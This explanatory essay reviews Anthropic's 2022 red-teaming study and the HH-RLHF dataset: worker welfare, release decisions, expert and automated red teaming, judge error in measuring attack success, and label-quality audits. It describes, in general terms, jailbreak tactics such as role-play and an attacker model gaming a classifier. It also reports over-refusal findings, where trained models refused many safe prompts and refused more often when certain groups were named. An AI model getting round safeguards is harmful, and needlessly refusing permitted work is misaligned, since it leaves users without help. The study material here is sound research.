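The red-team data had clear gaps. The models had been trained partly on Python code, yet nobody asked them for malicious software. Some workers asked for instructions that only a chemist or weapons specialist could evaluate, and Anthropic did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Anthropic's staff found successful attacks missing from the workers' data, such as asking the RLHF model to play a malicious character. Some workers also reused a single template with a few words changed, which let them finish more paid tasks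 quickly.

### Protecting the workers

Before collecting the data, the team interviewed people who had worked on protecting content moderators at large technology companies. On their advice, the team used the instructions to warn workers about what they might see and tell them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. No topic was compulsory. The team also suggested that workers take breaks, go for walks and limit their time on the task.

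Reviewers faced a different risk because they had to read disturbing conversations that other people had started. Anthropic gave this job only to workers from the freelance platform Upwork, with whom it had closer contact. These workers shared a chat channel with the research staff and could preview a transcript and skip it.

The professionals had also advised paying for time instead of output. Anthropic paid Upwork workers at least $20 an hour. But 307 of the 324 attackers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic estimated that they could complete at least two sets an hour, which would earn them at least the California minimum wage, then $15 an hour. Paying by the set gave workers a reason to hurry and probably contributed to the template attacks.

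Fifteen reviewers returned 49 survey responses rating how the work made them feel on a scale from 0 to 4. "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "attentive" 1.73. The low score for "upset" is somewhat reassuring, but the survey was optional and went to people who had already completed ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who found the work upsetting and quit before then.

### Publishing the transcripts

Anthropic released the attacks in August 2022 after weighing several arguments. Other researchers could use the attacks to build filters, study what successful attacks look like and develop automated ones. Few could afford to collect such data themselves, because the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The release also had a precedent in the Bot Adversarial Dialogues dataset, which held about 5,000 conversations with smaller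 models.

One risk of releasing the transcripts was that someone could train a deliberately harmful model on them. An independent researcher had done something similar in June 2022, training a model on posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum and deploying it. The transcripts might also upset readers, reveal weaknesses in deployed systems or give Anthropic bad publicity. The team removed conversations that a filter flagged for personal information and withheld the model that produced the harmlessness scores.

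Ganguli and colleagues judged that the benefits of releasing the data outweighed the risks. They had consulted academics and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models, who mostly favoured release, but they were uneasy about having decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such choices. They also asked the field to agree on who should do red teaming, how to protect red-teamers, what to tell them and what counts as success. Anthropic later reported, in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, that one of its free red-teaming datasets had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The downloads show wide interest, but they aren't evidence that anyone made a model safer.

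### From crowdworkers to experts

Much of what followed was already under way when the paper appeared. Ganguli and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022. They also cite earlier research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which one language model wrote attacks on another. That method produced about 500,000 opening questions, according to *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

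OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month as Anthropic's paper, so the paper can hardly have prompted the programme. More than 50 specialists in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity and law took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They could judge answers that crowdworkers could not. But OpenAI acknowledged that they were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they noticed.

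Anthropic's own move to experts has a clearer link to the 2022 study. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic contrasted its earlier research using crowdworkers with the specialist work that national security risks require. It had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who learned to get around the model's safeguards and judged whether its answers could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests it could repeat on later models. Working with experts filled one of the gaps that Ganguli and colleagues had admitted, although Anthropic gave the models' growing capabilities as its reason.

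Meta had more than 350 people attack *Llama 2*, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Like Anthropic's workers, they rated their conversations on a five-point scale, but theirs measured the degree of risk. Meta then measured the model's robustness by how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating answer. This reflects the effort an attack takes, which Anthropic's two measures did not.

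By 2024 OpenAI was combining manual and automated red-teaming methods. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how people write a first set of attacks and a model then generates many more. OpenAI reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's risks and testing. Ahmad and colleagues list the 2022 study among other laboratories' published practices, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI's methods came from Anthropic.

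Automating the attacks brings back the problem of grading them. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained a model to write prompts that would make GPT-3 state falsehoods. When they used a ready-made classifier to detect falsehood, the attacking model learned to write toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably marked as false. The attacks worked better with a new classifier trained on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled. Casper and colleagues also point out that if a classifier can already recognise a failure, a developer could use it to filter that failure out, so red teaming is more valuable for finding failures that nobody has defined yet. Open-ended human attacks like those of 2022 are well suited to finding such failures.

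### Shared definitions

The Frontier Model Forum defined red teaming in October 2023 as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopted that definition. The Forum's brief included case studies from four companies. In its case study, Anthropic described the biosecurity project rather than the crowdworker study, and called red teaming "presently more art than science".

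Governments took up red teaming too. Anthropic says it advocated for the voluntary commitments on security testing that companies made at the White House in July 2023. An executive order that October defined AI red teaming and called for guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also includes red teaming, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Anthropic's advocacy fits the call for standards in its 2022 paper, but the idea had many other backers, and crediting the study with these policies would overstate its influence.

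Shared red-teaming practices have been slow to develop. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported that Anthropic was still asking for standards nearly two years after the paper. The company also wanted developers to tie the release of new models to red-teaming results.

### What counts as a successful attack?

Ganguli and colleagues let workers decide what was harmful, and the dataset still reflects that choice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list HH-RLHF among four widely used red-teaming datasets and describe its definition of harm as human preference. They also interviewed 22 people who build or use such datasets and found that practitioners, when thinking about risk, tend to overlook who the user is and the context in which the model will be used.

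Many later researchers have not defined harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 23 gave no definition. Only five developed their own, while most of the others used an existing definition or let an automated judge decide what was harmful.

Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. A human annotator found that attacks succeeded at similar rates against both, 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and another at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two disagreed about which model was safer. The first judge missed many answers containing misinformation, and the second flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. The choice of judge can therefore reverse a comparison, although the human labels came from one person and the first judge's gap was not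 statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the problem with a formula. If α is the true success rate of an attack, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time. A judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures will report 60%. If on the other model's answers it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, it will report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet one model looks much safer.

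An attack's measured success also depends on the number of tries. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so comparing one method's best of many attempts with another's single attempt means little.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model. For the 2022 study, that would mean comparing the harmlessness score with independent human ratings at every model size. Anthropic's reviewers rated only conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so their ratings cannot show whether the score became more or less reliable as the RLHF models grew.

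## What is in HH-RLHF, how good is it, and who has used it?

Anthropic collected the comparisons in HH-RLHF in three batches as its assistant improved.

| Batch | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the best of 16 answers from that model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
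| Online | RLHF models, replaced about weekly | 22,000 | None |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

A conversation usually yields about four comparisons, so the whole set comes from roughly 40,000 conversations. Each line of the released files holds a pair of texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the harmlessness files, "chosen" marks the less harmful answer, which is the one the worker did not pick. Anthropic describes the harmlessness data as coming only from its base models, so the 2,000 comparisons from rejection sampling may be missing from the release.

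The red-team transcripts are a separate set of whole conversations. Each includes the model's size and type, the worker's plan and success rating, the harmlessness score and an anonymous worker number, so outsiders can repeat much of the August paper's analysis.

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons first, promised in its April paper to release the harmlessness comparisons later, and released the transcripts in August. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, list the dataset's licence as MIT, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. But Anthropic says it intends the data for research, "especially research that can make models less harmful".

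### The case for sharing the data

Bai and colleagues complained that alignment researchers did not usually publish their preference data. They thought that safety failures in advanced systems would be almost impossible to deal with if each organisation kept its knowledge to itself, and that sharing data was the easiest remedy. Companies that build preference data from their users' conversations can cite privacy as a reason not to share it, so the researchers wanted developers to keep alignment data separate from commercial data.

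Bai and colleagues also made the political argument that private companies were deciding how AI models should behave with little openness, and that the people with power over those decisions had a financial interest in them. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a high-quality set of comparisons and give more of society a say in it. Developers could then train and test their models on a shared standard.

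Bai and colleagues accepted that language models can do harm but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". This part of the argument is weak, because soon afterwards in the same paper they warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. The harmlessness comparisons would be well suited to this, and Anthropic treated a similar risk as real when it was deciding whether to release the transcripts.

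### How workers made the labels

HH-RLHF was far from independent or representative. About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and early on about 20 people produced most of it. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, 20 had at least a college degree and none were over 54.

Anthropic chose its regular workers by their writing, which was easier to check than their judgment of answers. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They didn't define harm for the workers, but midway through the project they sent the regular workers suggestions, such as asking nonsensical questions like why machine screws matter in cooking pasta, and treating confident mistakes as harmful. They discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and they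 counted the rest equally.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that researchers and workers each find it with the same probability a and make independent mistakes. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63

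This gives a ≈ 0.75, or one wrong label in four. The assumptions are crude because many pairs have no clearly better answer, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was harder than average. They still considered the agreement poor compared with similar projects.

The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned from the workers' choices. This may be because training on thousands of choices averages out individual mistakes.

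The usual quality controls did not work well. Anthropic had workers review one another's conversations, but workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the answers in their conversations were harder to judge. Workers also often preferred answers with broken web links, although Anthropic had told them to reward honesty.

### What an outside audit found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, carried out what they believe was the first external audit of a preference dataset. They read about 4,200 "chosen" conversations from the harmlessness part, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

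- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The assistant did no harm because it failed. It misunderstood, repeated the question, asked for more information or produced nonsense.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The assistant complied with the attack or expressed harmful opinions, and the other answer was presumably worse.

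In one unhelpful case, a worker asked for a list of perverse words and the assistant replied with the literal placeholder "<one of the words from the list>".

Anthropic claimed only that the chosen answers were less harmful than the alternatives, not that they were good, as Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge. A preference model can still learn something true from a comparison between an appalling answer and a merely bad one, so on this view the 43.7% figure isn't an error rate.

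The figure matters much more when someone trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. Anthropic's April pipeline had no such stage, but many later ones do, including the one the auditors used in their experiments. A model trained that way copies harmful answers and failures along with the good ones. The unhelpful group is a problem even for a preference model, which can learn to reward misunderstanding a question as a way of being harmless.

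The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, with only one auditor reading each. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the overall shares stayed similar, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate (kappa 0.50). Their scheme also has no obvious category for ordinary answers to innocent questions, though the data includes questions like whether time only flows forward. The auditors call these prompts irrelevant, but some may have come from workers following Anthropic's advice to test the assistant with nonsense.

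More broadly, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a single label covers too much. The harmlessness part mixes violent crime, privacy, racism and rude jokes, and gives every comparison the same weight. A developer who wants to work on one of these problems cannot easily separate it from the rest.

### What models learn from it

To see how the data affects a model, the auditors used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO does without a separate preference model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. For a prompt x with chosen answer c and rejected answer d, it minimises

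−log σ( β [ log(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log(π(d|x) / π₀(d|x)) ] )

where π is the policy, π₀ the frozen copy, β a constant that controls how far the policy may drift, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This has the same form as Anthropic's formula for predicting workers' choices, with the policy's own probabilities taking the place of the preference scores.

The auditors trained three older models with little or no safety training on three versions of the data, then measured refusals on XSTest. Each cell gives the percentages of *safe* and *unsafe* prompts refused, in that order.

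| Model | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Full dataset without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 34 / 61 | 23 / 49 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16 / 44 | 17 / 39 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26 / 63 | 21 / 59 |

The harmlessness data clearly taught the models to refuse, and to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, but it also produced many needless refusals. The test identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it also counted some failed replies. For example, the GPT-2 model had learned replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand", which resemble the unhelpful answers in the data.

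Refusal rates also varied with the demographic group mentioned in the prompt. The auditors inserted each of 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part, so a model can learn to associate some groups with harm.

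Removing every conversation whose prompt contained an identity term reduced refusals for nearly all groups, which supports that explanation. But two of the three models also refused noticeably fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the drop may be due to having less harmlessness data. The models were also small, and the April paper had found that small preference models were much worse at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. Larger models might treat the groups more evenly, but this experiment didn't test them.

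### Why estimates of the noise differ

Estimates of the dataset's quality from 2026 look hard to reconcile. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF as potentially mislabelled. Kumar and colleagues found that only 6.6% of the chosen answers in their subset were unsafe, but that 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe.

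Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF. Their method scores one answer at a time, so they probably split each comparison in two and labelled the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. They then used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels conflicting with a trained classifier's predictions. Under this scheme, if a worker compared two good answers to a cooking question, the answers would get opposite labels, and Cleanlab might well flag one even though the worker had made no mistake.

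Their other results fit this explanation. Estimated noise was 1.4% to 6.1% in three datasets with absolute ratings, but 47.8% in SHP, which records preferences between answers, as HH-RLHF does. The 38.97% is better read as a reason not to treat relative labels as absolute than as the share of choices that workers got wrong.

Kumar and colleagues asked a different question. They had the AI model GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was safe in 49,388 comparisons that consisted of a single exchange. They kept only the 3,969 pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Their published percentages are enough to estimate the rest:

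| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | about 42,200 | 85% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 3,969 | 8% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | about 2,350 | 5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | about 900 | 2% |

The top row accounts for most of the supposed problem. HH-RLHF has only 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a subset of 49,388 must include helpfulness comparisons. When the request is for something like a recipe, both answers are normally safe. Such pairs are useless for teaching safety, but they aren't errors. Where the judge considered exactly one answer unsafe, the label favoured the safe answer about four times in five.

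Kumar and colleagues say that some rejected answers in HH-RLHF are safe because "rejected" means less helpful. That explanation fits the helpfulness part of the dataset but not their own example, in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The refusal is the *rejected* answer, and "Sure, what's your question?" is the chosen one. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the red-team prompts. If the pair came from the harmlessness part, the worker marked a polite refusal as the more harmful answer, which looks like a plain mistake.

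The 6.6% also seems far from the audit's 43.7% for harmful chosen answers. The audit covered only red-team conversations, including long ones that workers had steered towards worse and worse answers. GPT-4o-mini may have missed some harm as well. In a check on 200 answers from other models, it disagreed with human reviewers on 14, and 13 of those were harmful answers it had called safe.

A single quality score for a preference dataset means little unless it comes with the intended use, because the score depends heavily on how quality is defined. PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, had the lowest noise in Pan and colleagues' comparison, at 1.4%. Yet Kumar and colleagues judged 82.2% of its chosen answers unsafe, far more than in HH-RLHF.

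### Who has used it

Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF and over 1,000 citations of the April paper. They describe the dataset as the first open one built around helpfulness and harmlessness, goals that Google and Meta also have for Gemini and Llama 2. Sharing those goals doesn't prove that either company trained on Anthropic's data.

The auditors also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the April paper. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a benchmark for preference-learning methods or cited the paper as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or an alignment tax, often as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Few repeated the April paper's warning that its own data had caused part of the conflict.

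Some researchers have built new datasets from HH-RLHF. BeaverTails, with more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs, drew on its red-team data and added labels that the original lacked. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. About 45% of the preferred answers were still harmful, close to the audit's figure for HH-RLHF. Some pairs evidently contain no good answer even when harm is clearly defined, but the definitions let users find and remove the bad answers.

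Kumar and colleagues' cleaned dataset, PiKacHHU, combines their 3,969 pairs from HH-RLHF with 6,962 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose safety training had been removed. After ordinary DPO, the model's rate of harmful answers on one set of attacks fell from 94% to 16%, and it needlessly refused only 0.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The auditors' models had refused far more, but they were smaller and weaker. Kumar and colleagues did not train on the uncleaned data for comparison, so their results don't show whether the cleaning helped.

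*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) suggests that most of the human labels are unnecessary. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić trained models of at most half a billion parameters on 30% of the human labels and used them to label the remaining comparisons. Larger models trained on only the most confident 30% of these machine labels did better than models trained on the human labels for the same comparisons. On the harmlessness part, models trained on all the machine labels also did better than those trained on the human labels. This fits the idea that a model can average out workers' mistakes. However, each result came from a single run, and another reward model did the scoring, so part of the gain may reflect what reward models have in common.

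AI-labelled data has taken over some of HH-RLHF's role. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) used UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, for its main experiments and HH-RLHF as one of seven test sets. Its method can treat a doubtful label as reversed or as a tie during training, which would suit HH-RLHF's many near-equal pairs. On the HH-RLHF test, its 7-billion-parameter model beat ordinary DPO 65% of the time, but its 1.5-billion-parameter model won only 46% of the time. Pan and colleagues also left HH-RLHF out of their main experiments and trained on UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer.

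These few papers show that researchers in 2026 still train and test on HH-RLHF, often with an AI model checking or replacing the human labels, but the sample is too small to measure how far the dataset's use has declined. Anthropic had stopped relying on human labels for harm by December 2022. Some large companies have since published preference data, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer dataset has about 37,000 rated answers.
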